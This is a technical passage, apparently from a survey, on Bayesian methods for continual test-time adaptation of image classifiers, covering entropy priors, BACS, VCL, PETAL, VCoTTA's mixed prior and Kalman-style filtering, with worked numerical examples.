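Suppose that two classes have Gaussian distributions with unit variance and means four units apart. The best possible classifier makes 2.3% errors. If fog moves the means to one unit apart, the best possible classifier makes 31% errors, and the correct class probabilities for many images are close to 50/50. The entropy prior, which encodes a belief about clear images, still favours weights that give these foggy images confident labels.

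Grandvalet and Bengio tested how much this matters with two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, varying their overlap and the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data across 75 settings. On average, a classifier trained on the labelled examples alone had 14.9% error. The entropy prior lowered this to 14.1%, while knowing every label would have lowered it to 10.4%. Most of the benefit came in the settings where the classes barely overlapped.

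Unlabelled inputs can also fail to help when every input has a definite label. In another test, the labels were definite, so the true conditional entropy was zero, but the true boundary ran through the middle of both clouds instead of between them. A mixture model, which fits one cloud to each class, got steadily worse as unlabelled data were added. The entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because cross-validation set $\lambda$ close to zero. Cross-validation needs labelled examples, and the stream in CTTA has none, so the engineer has to fix $\lambda$ before knowing whether the assumption will hold.

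Entropy minimization may work better in TTA than with an untrained classifier. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, point out that the source model's boundary already fits the classes well, so entropy minimization only has to move it to a nearby gap. This argument is plausible for moderate shifts, but it weakens as the source model's error rises.

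Inputs can also be linked to weights without relying on low entropy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the weight prior depend jointly on the training inputs and the new input, which is meant to anticipate worse predictions under a shift. An unlabelled image can then change the posterior because it looks unlike the training inputs.

### Carrying the source data as a distribution

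The entropy prior was designed for labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same source. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, extended it to shifted inputs in a method called BACS. They give the training inputs and the test inputs separate distributions but one shared classifier, and apply an entropy factor to each:

$$p(\theta\mid\phi,\tilde\phi)\propto\mu(\theta)\,e^{-\alpha H_\phi(\theta)}\,e^{-\tilde\alpha H_{\tilde\phi}(\theta)} .$$

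They set $\alpha=0$, because the training images already have labels. The other obstacle is that the training data are no longer available at test time. Zhou and Levine therefore summarize them beforehand in an approximate posterior $q(\theta)\approx p(\theta\mid D)$, and adapt to $m$ test inputs by maximizing

$$\log q(\theta)-\frac{\tilde\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m H(Y\mid\tilde x_j,\theta).$$

The distribution $q$ comes from SWAG-diagonal, which records the weights at successive points of ordinary training and fits an independent Gaussian to each weight.

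The toy classifier illustrates the trade-off between the two terms. Three updates moved the shift $b$ from 0 to 1.23 and ruined the predictions, yet they lowered the mean entropy of the four images from 0.55 to 0.40. If $q$ is the Gaussian from the earlier penalty calculation, the penalty for that move is about 3.0. The ruined classifier therefore scores higher than the source classifier only if $\tilde\alpha$ exceeds about 20. A narrower $q$ would raise that threshold, but it would also block useful adaptation.

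Both effects appeared in the experiments. When Zhou and Levine adapted a whole network without the $q$ term, accuracy on many ImageNet-C corruptions fell to nearly zero. With the term, accuracy still fell that far for the contrast corruption at the highest severity. In a transfer from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the term held the weights too close to their starting point, and the network did better without it. Zhou and Levine suspect that simple Gaussians describe the true posterior poorly.

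BACS also averages the predictions of ten networks, trained from different random starting points and adapted separately. Entropy minimization makes each network confident, so no single network gives a useful estimate of uncertainty. But if the networks are confident in different labels, the averaged prediction is not confident. The results below are averages over all ImageNet-C corruptions and severities.

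| Method | Networks | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 1 | 57.1% | 2.04 |
| BACS | 1 | 58.1% | 2.04 |
| TENT | 10 | 62.4% | 1.79 |
| BACS | 10 | 63.0% | 1.73 |

Averaging accounts for most of the improvement. The $q$ term adds a percentage point or less of accuracy and doesn't improve the NLL of a single network, though it does let BACS train every weight. More adaptation did not produce the same gains as averaging. On CIFAR10-C, making five passes over the test images instead of one raised the accuracy of a single TENT network from 84.3% to 85.2%, but worsened its NLL from 0.79 to 0.85. Zhou and Levine adapted to one shift at a time, so these results don't show what would happen on a changing stream.

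### Turning each posterior into the next prior

For a changing stream, the standard recipe is the chaining mentioned earlier, in which each posterior serves as the next prior. If datasets $D_1, D_2,\dots$ arrive one after another, then

$$p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid D_{1:t-1})\,p(D_t\mid\theta).$$

Bayesian inference can use the posterior from earlier data as the prior for new data, so the old data are no longer needed. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that, with exact posteriors, this gives the same answer as a single update on all the data. The order of the datasets doesn't matter either. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this recursion as inherently suited to continual learning.

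Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, made the recursion practical for neural networks. Their method, VCL, keeps an approximate posterior $q_{t-1}$ with an independent Gaussian for each weight. It multiplies $q_{t-1}$ by the new likelihood and then finds the closest member of the same Gaussian family:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(\theta)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z_t}\,q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(D_t\mid\theta)\Big),$$

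where $Z_t$ is a normalizing constant. This is equivalent to maximizing the ELBO with $q_{t-1}$ as the prior. Weights that earlier data pinned down have small variances, so moving them is expensive, and the others stay free to learn. The procedure is exact if every true posterior belongs to the Gaussian family. For neural networks that is rarely the case, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that repeated approximations may accumulate errors. As a precaution they add a version that stores a few labelled examples from each dataset.

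The recursion requires the new labels to be independent of the old data given the true weights, $p(D_t\mid\theta,D_{1:t-1})=p(D_t\mid\theta)$. Human labels can meet this condition, but pseudo-labels violate it because the model calculates them from the image and a posterior that depends on earlier data. Given the image and the current model, a pseudo-label adds no information about the true weights. Treating it as an observed label therefore counts the existing posterior as new evidence.

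A one-number example shows the damage. Suppose that the true value of a weight is 0 and the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the model starts out right. It then receives ten pseudo-observations, all equal to 1, and treats each as an independent measurement with variance 1. If the estimate before update $t$ has mean $m_{t-1}$ and variance $v_{t-1}$, an observation $y_t$ gives

$$\frac{1}{v_t}=\frac{1}{v_{t-1}}+1,\qquad m_t=v_t\Big(\frac{m_{t-1}}{v_{t-1}}+y_t\Big).$$

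After $n$ observations at 1 the mean is $n/(n+1)$ and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

| Pseudo-observations at 1 | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

After ten updates, the true value lies three standard deviations from the mean, so the model is confident in a wrong estimate. A warning based on the posterior's width would not go off, because the posterior narrows at every step. Recovery is also slow. It takes 14 correct observations at 0 to bring the true value back within two standard deviations.

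If all ten pseudo-observations repeat the same mistake, they should count as only one observation. The correct posterior then has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.71, with the truth well inside its range. Overcounting makes the model overconfident even when the pseudo-observations don't move the estimate. If the prior mean is 1 instead, with the truth still at 0, and the model observes its own mean ten times, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation again shrinks to 0.30. The same error that was a harmless one standard deviation at the start is now 3.3 standard deviations.

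The same risk takes a different form in the framework of Corrales and Ríos Insua, which treats $\exp(-\beta\ell)$ as a stand-in for the likelihood. Here $\ell$ can be the entropy, a pseudo-label loss or another loss that needs no labels, and $\beta$ sets how much the new batch counts. For a single batch, this gives the same product as the entropy prior. On a stream, however, the exponential counts as new evidence, so each step multiplies the posterior by another such factor. Corrales and Ríos Insua acknowledge that repeated updating can lead to instability or forgetting.

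For this reason, Lyu, Du and colleagues (2024) reject the plain recursion for CTTA in *Variational Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, which introduced VCoTTA. They instead use a prior that mixes the source model and the teacher.

### Failures with true labels

Even with correct labels, a neural network trained using the recursion can forget earlier tasks. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) divided the handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and trained on them in turn. Variational continual learning (VCL) with a single output layer remembered the earlier tasks hardly better than ordinary training without a prior. It did better with a separate output layer for each task, but that requires knowing which task an image belongs to.

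To test whether the Gaussian approximation caused the forgetting, Kessler and colleagues replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that converges on the true posterior given enough time. They used a tiny network and five tasks with two-dimensional inputs. After each task, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the sampled weights and used it as the prior for the next task. A network trained on all five tasks together reached 100% accuracy, which shows that some set of weights solves them all, but the network trained sequentially still forgot the earlier tasks.

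They traced the failure to the fitted mixture, which removed probability from regions of weight space needed for the next task. Samples from the mixture predicted the current task as well as the original samples did, so a test on current data would have missed the problem. This is strong evidence that the recursion is difficult, although it comes from very small problems.

Exact inference can also fail if the model is wrong. In another example, Kessler and colleagues estimated a single number from 110 observations centred on −1, followed by 110 centred on +1. The exact posterior settles near 0, which fits neither group. With 20 observations in the first group and 200 in the second, it settles near 0.8, and the estimate for the first group is mostly lost. Both posteriors are very narrow, with a standard deviation about 7% of the noise in one observation, because the model assumes that all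 the data share one fixed value. The same problem arises when a stream changes from fog to blur, if no single setting of the weights fits both.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should model how the data arise rather than use each posterior over network weights as the next prior. Their alternative uses exact Bayesian formulas to update an average feature vector for each class. It relies on stored labelled examples, so it cannot be applied directly to CTTA.

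Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, kept the weight posterior but made each update depend on several earlier ones. In the simplest version, update $t$ maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{q_t}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-i}{n}\log p(D_{t-i}\mid\theta)\Big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-i-1}\big).$$

One bad posterior now accounts for only $1/n$ of the penalty. The test used ten digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. VCL's average accuracy over the tasks seen so far fell from 95% after two tasks to 78% after ten. The accuracy of a version that gives more weight to recent posteriors fell from 97% to 89%. Including older posteriors improved results up to a point, then made them worse.

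The new objective also retrains on recent labelled data, which could explain part of the gain. Replay alone probably doesn't explain all of it, since VCL with stored examples reached only 81%. The remedy is less promising for an unlabelled stream. Averaging helps when the posteriors' errors partly cancel, but if the same wrong pseudo-labels shaped all the posteriors, they will share an error.

### PETAL

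PETAL, a method for CTTA, avoids the chain of posteriors by keeping the source posterior fixed. Brahma and Rai (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, start from the same model as BACS but replace the entropy with CoTTA's loss, the cross-entropy $H^{xe}$ between the teacher's prediction $y'$ and the student's prediction $y$:

$$p(\theta\mid\phi)\propto p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda H^{xe}(y',\,y\mid x)} .$$

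They call this a partly data-dependent prior, since it uses the inputs but no true labels. Minimising entropy always pushes the student towards more confidence, whereas cross-entropy with a given teacher is lowest when the student agrees with the teacher. If the student and teacher both give car C a 60% probability of being a truck, minimising entropy raises the student's probability further, while the cross-entropy gradient is zero.

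Brahma and Rai then follow the steps of BACS. They allow the test inputs a different distribution, drop the cross-entropy on the labelled data, and replace those data with a SWAG-diagonal posterior $q(\theta)$. For $M$ test inputs the result is

$$\log p(\theta\mid D,U)=\log q(\theta)-\frac{\bar\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H^{xe}(y'_m,y_m\mid\bar x_m),$$

up to a constant, where $U$ is the set of test inputs $\bar x_m$. If SWAG-diagonal assigns weight $d$ the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$, then

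$$\log q(\theta)=-\frac12\sum_d\frac{(\theta_d-\mu_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2}+\text{const}.$$

The $\log q(\theta)$ term penalizes moving each weight away from its mean under $q$, and the penalty is stronger for weights that source training determined more precisely. Moving a weight by 0.1 from its mean adds 2 to the loss if its standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.02 if it is 0.5. Removing this term leaves only CoTTA's loss, so CoTTA is a special case.

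The student and the teacher both start at the mean of $q$, which is in effect the ordinary source model. For each batch, PETAL does the following:

1. The teacher supplies a target for every image in the same way as in CoTTA. These targets are also the output.
2. The student predicts the same images and takes one gradient step up the objective $\mathcal L=\log q(\theta)-\frac{\bar\lambda}{|B|}\sum H^{xe}$, where $|B|$ is the batch size.
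3. The teacher moves a small step towards the student.
4. PETAL squares the gradient of $\mathcal L$ for each weight, $F_d=(\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_d)^2$, and returns the 3% of the student's weights with the lowest values to the source model.

The squared gradients approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. CoTTA restores randomly chosen weights, so it sometimes erases useful adaptation. PETAL restores only the weights that seem to matter least for the current batch. On the standard CIFAR10-C stream, PETAL's mean error was 15.95%, compared with 16.16% for PETAL with random restoration and 16.29% for CoTTA.

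Choosing which weights to restore by this score has two weaknesses. First, the gradient depends on the teacher's targets, so a wrong target can give a weight a large gradient and therefore a high score, and the weight then keeps its change. Second, the score is low when the teacher's gradient cancels the gradient of the penalty that draws the weight back toward its source value. The method can therefore reset a weight that has moved far and matters a great deal.

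Fixing $q$ prevents prior drift. The penalty always measures distance from the source model, so it grows as small wrong steps add up. The teacher has no such protection, so errors in past students' weights still affect later targets through it. PETAL therefore limits how far this feedback loop can move the weights but does not remove the loop.

PETAL also adapts a point estimate, storing one value per weight for the student and one for the teacher. It uses the variances from SWAG-diagonal only to set how strongly each weight is pulled toward its source value. No update produces a new posterior, so the estimated uncertainty about the weights cannot shrink falsely, as it did in the one-number example, but it cannot grow either. PETAL also doesn't average over different networks, the step that gave BACS most of its improvement.

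## VCoTTA, a variational method with a mixed prior

PETAL's prior never changes, so it cannot drift, but it also cannot incorporate anything from the stream. Lyu and colleagues wanted a prior that adapts to the stream without retaining every past mistake. Their method, VCoTTA, keeps a Gaussian distribution over the weights throughout adaptation. It builds the prior for each update by combining the source model's fixed distribution with the teacher's, which changes during adaptation.

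The derivation starts from the entropy prior. For unlabelled inputs $U_t$ and a weight prior $p_t(\theta)$, the evidence lower bound becomes

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[H(U_t\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p_t(\theta)\big).$$

Lyu and colleagues argue that the entropy term makes predictions overconfident and that the KL term measures distance from a prior that may already be wrong. VCoTTA therefore replaces the entropy with a loss that compares the student with the teacher, and it uses a mixture of source and teacher as the prior instead of the previous posterior. After these changes, $q$ no longer approximates the posterior given all the inputs so far. The Bayesian derivation still explains the form of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting uncertainty estimates are correct.

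### Warm-up on the source data

VCoTTA starts with an ordinary pretrained network and turns it into a Bayesian neural network (BNN) by training it further on the labelled source data $D_0$. This variational warm-up looks for

$$q_0=\arg\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(\theta)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1{Z_0}\,p(\theta)\,p(D_0\mid\theta)\Big),$$

where the prior $p(\theta)$ comes from the pretrained weights. A single set of weights has no spread, so the engineer also has to choose an initial standard deviation for each weight. Training then adjusts the means and the standard deviations together.

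Doing this efficiently requires the local reparameterization trick, which draws random layer outputs instead of random weights. Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, and its two weights have means 0.5 and 0.3 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2. Its output is Gaussian with mean $1\times0.5+2\times0.3=1.1$ and variance $1\times0.01+4\times0.04=0.17$. The network draws one number from that distribution for each image, and gradients flow back to both means and both standard deviations.

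Warm-up gives each weight a distribution, whose width determines how strongly later changes to that weight are penalised, as in PETAL. The resulting distribution over all the weights, $q_0$, is the only part of the later prior that pseudo-labels have not influenced, so protection against prior drift depends on the quality of $q_0$.

Unlike TENT, VCoTTA needs the source data once, for its warm-up before deployment. The data can then be deleted, and adaptation on the test stream follows the usual CTTA rule of no access to source data. But someone who receives only the trained network, without its training set, cannot run VCoTTA as described.

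In a version with ordinary cross-entropy, omitting the warm-up raised the error on CIFAR10-C from 13.9% to 18.4%. The benefit of warm-up could come from the weight variances it adds, the extra training on labelled images, or both. Giving an ordinary network the same extra training would separate the two effects.

### Student, teacher and targets

The student is the variational distribution, a Gaussian with mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each weight. The teacher has the same form, with means $\bar\mu_d$ and standard deviations $\bar\sigma_d$. VCoTTA also stores the source distribution, so it keeps six numbers per weight, whereas CoTTA keeps three.

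To produce a target, the teacher predicts the image and up to 32 randomly altered copies of it. CoTTA averages over all the copies. VCoTTA keeps only those on which the teacher is more confident than on the original by at least a margin $\epsilon$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\log\bar p'(x)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb 1\big[f(\bar p(x_i'))>f(\bar p(x))+\epsilon\big]\,\log\bar p(x_i')}{\sum_i \mathbb 1\big[f(\bar p(x_i'))>f(\bar p(x))+\epsilon\big]}.$$

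Here $x_i'$ is an altered copy and $f$ measures confidence. If no copy passes, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation needs a fallback, presumably the prediction on the original image.

VCoTTA selects copies this way because an alteration sometimes undoes part of the corruption and gives the teacher a clearer image, but the selection can also strengthen a mistake. Suppose the teacher gives the misread car C a 60% probability of being a truck, and gives four altered copies 80%, 70%, 50% and 45%. CoTTA's average is 61%. VCoTTA, with a margin of 0.01 and the top class's probability as the confidence measure, keeps only the first two copies, so its target, rescaled to sum to one, is 75% truck. *Dual Strategies for Test Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the same danger in methods that train on low-entropy predictions, where confident errors pass as reliable and adaptation reinforces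 them.

The best margin differed between datasets, from 0.01 on CIFAR10-C to 0.3 on CIFAR100-C. Lyu and colleagues compared margins by their error rates, which requires labels. Needing labels to choose the margin is a small problem on CIFAR10-C, where the error stayed between 13.1% and 13.3% for every margin they tried, but a larger one on ImageNet-C, where increasing the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the error by 1.5 percentage points.

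The student then learns from the target $y'$ through a symmetric cross-entropy. For a student prediction $\hat y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SCE}}=-\sum_c y'_c\log\hat y_c-\sum_c\hat y_c\log y'_c ,$$

averaged over random draws of the student's weights. The first sum is CoTTA's loss. Lyu and colleagues add the second to balance the gradients from confident and unconfident predictions.

The second sum has a side effect that matters for error accumulation. If $u_c$ is the student's logit for class $c$, then

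$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SCE}}}{\partial u_c}=(y'_c-\hat y_c)+\hat y_c\Big(\log y'_c-\sum_k\hat y_k\log y'_k\Big).$$

When the student and teacher predict the same probabilities, the first part is zero and the second part equals TENT's entropy gradient. If both give car C a 60% probability of being a truck, symmetric cross-entropy pushes the score towards "truck" by 0.10, the same amount that C contributed to TENT's first step in the toy example. If the teacher's target stays fixed at 60%, the student minimizes this loss at about 69%. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student, so the next target is slightly above 60%.

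So the loss meant to replace entropy minimization partly restores it. This may help when most predictions are right, and symmetric cross-entropy had lower error than ordinary cross-entropy on the two CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-C its error was slightly higher, at 64.7% against 64.2%. Any protection VCoTTA has against its own confident mistakes must come mainly from the prior.

### The mixed prior and its bound

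The prior for each update is

$$p_t(\theta)=\alpha\,q_0(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar q_t(\theta),$$

where $q_0$ is the source distribution from the warm-up, $\bar q_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Drawing from this mixture means choosing the source with probability $\alpha$ or the teacher otherwise, then drawing all the weights from the chosen one. Lyu and colleagues argue that the source alone would restrict adaptation too much, while the teacher alone would drift.

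The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed formula. VCoTTA replaces it with an upper bound that follows from the convexity of the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_t)\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q_t).$$

Each divergence on the right is between two Gaussians and easy to calculate. For a single weight,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)\big)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12 .$$

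The student's complete loss is $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SCE}}$ plus the right-hand side of the bound. It omits the factor $\lambda$ from the derivation, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$.

Since the bound overstates the penalty, minimizing this loss still maximizes a valid lower bound on the ELBO with the mixed prior, once the student-teacher loss has taken the place of the entropy term. The inequality is tight only when source and teacher are identical, as they are before the first update. The further the teacher moves, the less the penalty resembles the one for a mixture. Writing out the logarithms shows what it resembles instead:

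$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q_t)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)-\log Z,\qquad g=\frac{q_0^{\,\alpha}\,\bar q_t^{\,1-\alpha}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, so the penalty is smallest when $q=g$. This $g$ is a weighted geometric pool, which multiplies the two densities where the mixture adds them. For Gaussians it is again a single Gaussian, with variance $\sigma_g^2$ and mean $\mu_g$ given by

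$$\frac1{\sigma_g^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\bar\sigma^2},\qquad \mu_g=\sigma_g^2\Big(\frac{\alpha\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For example, one weight might have a source distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and a teacher distribution with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.2. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mixture has two peaks, with an overall mean of 1.30 and standard deviation of 0.34. The pool has one peak, with a mean of 1.12 and standard deviation of 0.13. The table gives the penalty for three possible student distributions.

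| Student distribution | Divergence from the mixture | Penalty VCoTTA uses |
|---|---|---|
| Same as source (mean 1.0) | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Same as pool (mean 1.12) | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Same as teacher (mean 1.6) | 0.6 | 9.4 |

Under the mixture, the student's penalty for copying the teacher would be as small as for copying the source, but under the bound, copying the teacher brings by far the largest penalty. The nominal weights are equal, but the source supplies 80% of the pool's mean because its distribution is narrower. If the teacher's standard deviation fell to 0.05, the shares would reverse, and the pool's mean would be 1.48. How strongly the source constrains the student therefore depends as much on the widths of the two distributions as on $\alpha$.

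The difference is much larger for a whole network. The mixture always contains the teacher's distribution with weight $1-\alpha$, so the divergence of a student that copies the teacher cannot exceed $\log\frac1{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, that is 0.69 for all the weights together, no matter how far the teacher has drifted. A true mixture prior would therefore barely restrain a network with millions of weights from following a bad teacher. The bound adds a penalty for every weight and grows with the square of the distance from the source, so the approximation limits prior drift more than the stated mixture does.

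### How much old evidence survives

The pool also limits the false certainty that comes from counting pseudo-labels as evidence. Take the earlier one-number example, with a true value of 0 and every pseudo-observation at 1, but suppose that the prior before each update is a pool of the original prior and the last posterior. If $c_n$ is the number of pseudo-observations that the posterior effectively contains after $n$ updates, then

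$$c_n=(1-\alpha)\,c_{n-1}+1,\qquad\text{which approaches } \frac1\alpha .$$

The posterior never holds more evidence than two pseudo-observations would provide when $\alpha=0.5$, or ten when $\alpha=0.1$. The next table gives the distance between the posterior mean and the true value, in posterior standard deviations.

| Pseudo-observations at 1 | Plain recursion | Pool, $\alpha=0.1$ | Pool, $\alpha=0.5$ |
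|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A slow-moving teacher delays convergence to these limits but doesn't change them, because the teacher and student are identical once their values settle. If the pseudo-labels stop shifting the posterior in one direction, it gradually returns to the source. VCoTTA can therefore do without CoTTA's random restoration.

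The estimate is still wrong, however. While the wrong pseudo-labels continue, its mean settles at 0.67 with $\alpha=0.5$ and at 0.91 with $\alpha=0.1$. The limit also applies to correct pseudo-labels, so a long run of correctly labeled foggy images counts for no more than $1/\alpha$ observations. Brahma and Rai's PETAL is at one end of this trade-off, with a prior that discards everything learned from the stream, and the plain recursion is at the other.

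The student's widths follow the same logic in a real network. If the student-teacher loss has curvature $c$ in some weight near its minimum, the best standard deviation for that weight satisfies

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}=\frac1{\sigma_g^2}+c .$$

Pseudo-labels that are very sensitive to a weight narrow that weight's distribution, whether or not the labels are correct. The source model's share of the mixed prior keeps the distribution from narrowing indefinitely, but only while $\alpha$ stays well above zero.

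The pool's standard deviation also depends on the widths of the source and teacher and not on the distance between their means, so it doesn't show how far apart they are. If the teacher's mean moved from 1.6 to 16, the pool's standard deviation would stay at 0.13, whereas the mixture's would rise to about 7.5. Large weight variances would be a useful warning that adaptation had gone far from the source, but VCoTTA's penalty doesn't produce them.

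### Which model gets more weight

VCoTTA recalculates $\alpha$ from the predictions of the source model and the teacher on the altered copies. In the first version of the paper, the formula is

$$\alpha=\frac1{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\frac{e^{H(U_i\mid\theta_0)/\tau}}{e^{H(U_i\mid\theta_0)/\tau}+e^{H(U_i\mid\bar\theta)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of alterations, $\theta_0$ and $\bar\theta$ are the source and teacher weights, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply $\alpha$ responds to a difference in entropy. Lyu and colleagues write that the mean entropy serves "to represent the confidence of the two prior models".

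High entropy means low confidence, but $\alpha$ in this formula grows with the source model's entropy. With a source entropy of 1.5, a teacher entropy of 0.5 and $\tau=1$, the source model gets 73% of the weight even though it is less certain. With minus signs in the exponents, it would get 27%. For the weight in the table above, the choice of sign changes the pool's mean from 1.05 to 1.24.

The explanation in the text fits the version with minus signs better, since the usual reason for measuring confidence is to trust the more confident model. But the printed version can help when the teacher collapses. Suppose the teacher gives every image in a 1,000-class stream the same label with full confidence, so its entropy is 0, while the source model's entropy is 4. At $\tau=1$, the printed formula gives the source 98% of the weight and pulls the student away from the collapsed teacher. With minus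 signs, the source gets 2%, and the posterior in the one-number example could then hold evidence equivalent to about 56 pseudo-observations. As the teacher became more confident, the prior would hold the student less closely to the source, which is the feedback that the mixed prior should prevent.

The printed sign has the opposite weakness. A teacher that has adapted well to fog should be more accurate and more confident than the source model, so the formula shifts weight to the source when the source is least useful. On CIFAR10-C, Lyu and colleagues report 13.1% error with the adaptive weight and 14.7% with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5, so the rule they ran was better than equal weighting. That result doesn't show which sign they used, and because $\alpha$ also sets the final output, it doesn't isolate the effect on the prior. The sign is worth checking in any implementation before relying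 on the method.

Newer work questions entropy as a measure of confidence, whichever sign it is given. *BayesTTA* (2025) is a Bayesian method for vision-language models on gradually changing streams. It treats entropy-based confidence as a source of error accumulation because it becomes unreliable as the inputs drift. *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also weights models by confidence, but uses the probability of the top class to avoid what it calls "Entropy Bias".

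Entropy and top-class probability can rank predictions differently. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives 60% to one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 3.4, while a 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of only 0.7. Top-class probability may better indicate which label will be chosen, but a collapsed teacher gets a perfect score on both measures.

### Teacher update and prediction

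After each student update, the teacher takes a small step towards the student in both of its parameters:

$$\bar\mu\leftarrow\beta\bar\mu+(1-\beta)\mu,\qquad \bar\sigma\leftarrow\beta\bar\sigma+(1-\beta)\sigma .$$

When $\beta$ is close to 1, one bad batch has little effect on the next prior. Errors in the same direction over many batches still accumulate in the prior, and only the part of the prior that comes from the source model limits them.

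Here too, the teacher's standard deviation doesn't reflect how far the student's mean has moved from the teacher's, because the update averages the standard deviations separately from the means. Suppose the teacher has mean 1.0, the student has mean 1.6, both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta=0.99$. The new teacher has mean 1.006 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A distribution that drew from the old teacher 99% of the time and from the student 1% of the time would have a standard deviation of 0.12.

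VCoTTA does not require a signal when the corruption changes, because the algorithm runs the same three steps on all inputs: predict, update the student, update the teacher. The derivation does number the domains, and at the start of each one it uses the previous student's distribution in place of the teacher's.

For prediction, VCoTTA returns to the mixture. In principle it averages over the weights,

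$$p_t(y\mid x)=\alpha\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,q_0(\theta)\,d\theta+(1-\alpha)\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\bar q_t(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

but in practice Lyu and colleagues use only the mean weights, to avoid random variation in the output. The prediction becomes $\alpha f_{\mu_0}(x)+(1-\alpha)f_{\bar\mu}(x)$, a weighted average of two ordinary networks. The standard deviations influence training, through the student's random draws and the KL penalty, and then drop out of the answer.

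This can change the stated probability a lot. If an image's score has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 under the weight distribution, the mean weights give its leading class a probability of 88%, while averaging over the distribution gives about 78%. Averaging source and teacher softens a prediction when the two disagree, but if both are confidently wrong about the same foggy car, the output will be too, however wide the distributions over their weights.

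## Bayesian methods that let the weights change over time

VCoTTA protects the weights from accumulated errors by pulling each update back towards the source model. This pull also hinders adaptation to permanent changes, for instance after a vehicle gets a different type of camera. Filtering methods instead assume that the best weights change over time. Evidence from an hour ago is then partly out of date, so these methods have to increase the uncertainty about the weights before each update.

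### Predicting before updating

Let $\theta_t$ be the best weights at step $t$, and let a transition model $p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{t-1})$ describe how they can move. The predict step carries the last posterior forward, and the update step then applies Bayes' rule to the new batch:

$$p(\theta_t\mid D_{1:t-1})=\int p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{t-1})\,p(\theta_{t-1}\mid D_{1:t-1})\,d\theta_{t-1},$$

$$p(\theta_t\mid D_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(D_t\mid\theta_t)\,p(\theta_t\mid D_{1:t-1}).$$

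If the weights never move, the predict step changes nothing and the plain recursion returns. The Kalman filter solves both steps exactly when all the relations are linear and all the noise is Gaussian. For one weight that moves by a random amount with variance $q$ at each step, and an observation $y_t$ with noise variance $r$, the predict step is

$$m_{t|t-1}=m_{t-1},\qquad v_{t|t-1}=v_{t-1}+q,$$

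and the update step is

$$K_t=\frac{v_{t|t-1}}{v_{t|t-1}+r},\qquad m_t=m_{t|t-1}+K_t\,(y_t-m_{t|t-1}),\qquad v_t=(1-K_t)\,v_{t|t-1}.$$

The gain $K_t$ is the fraction of the gap between prediction and observation that the estimate closes.

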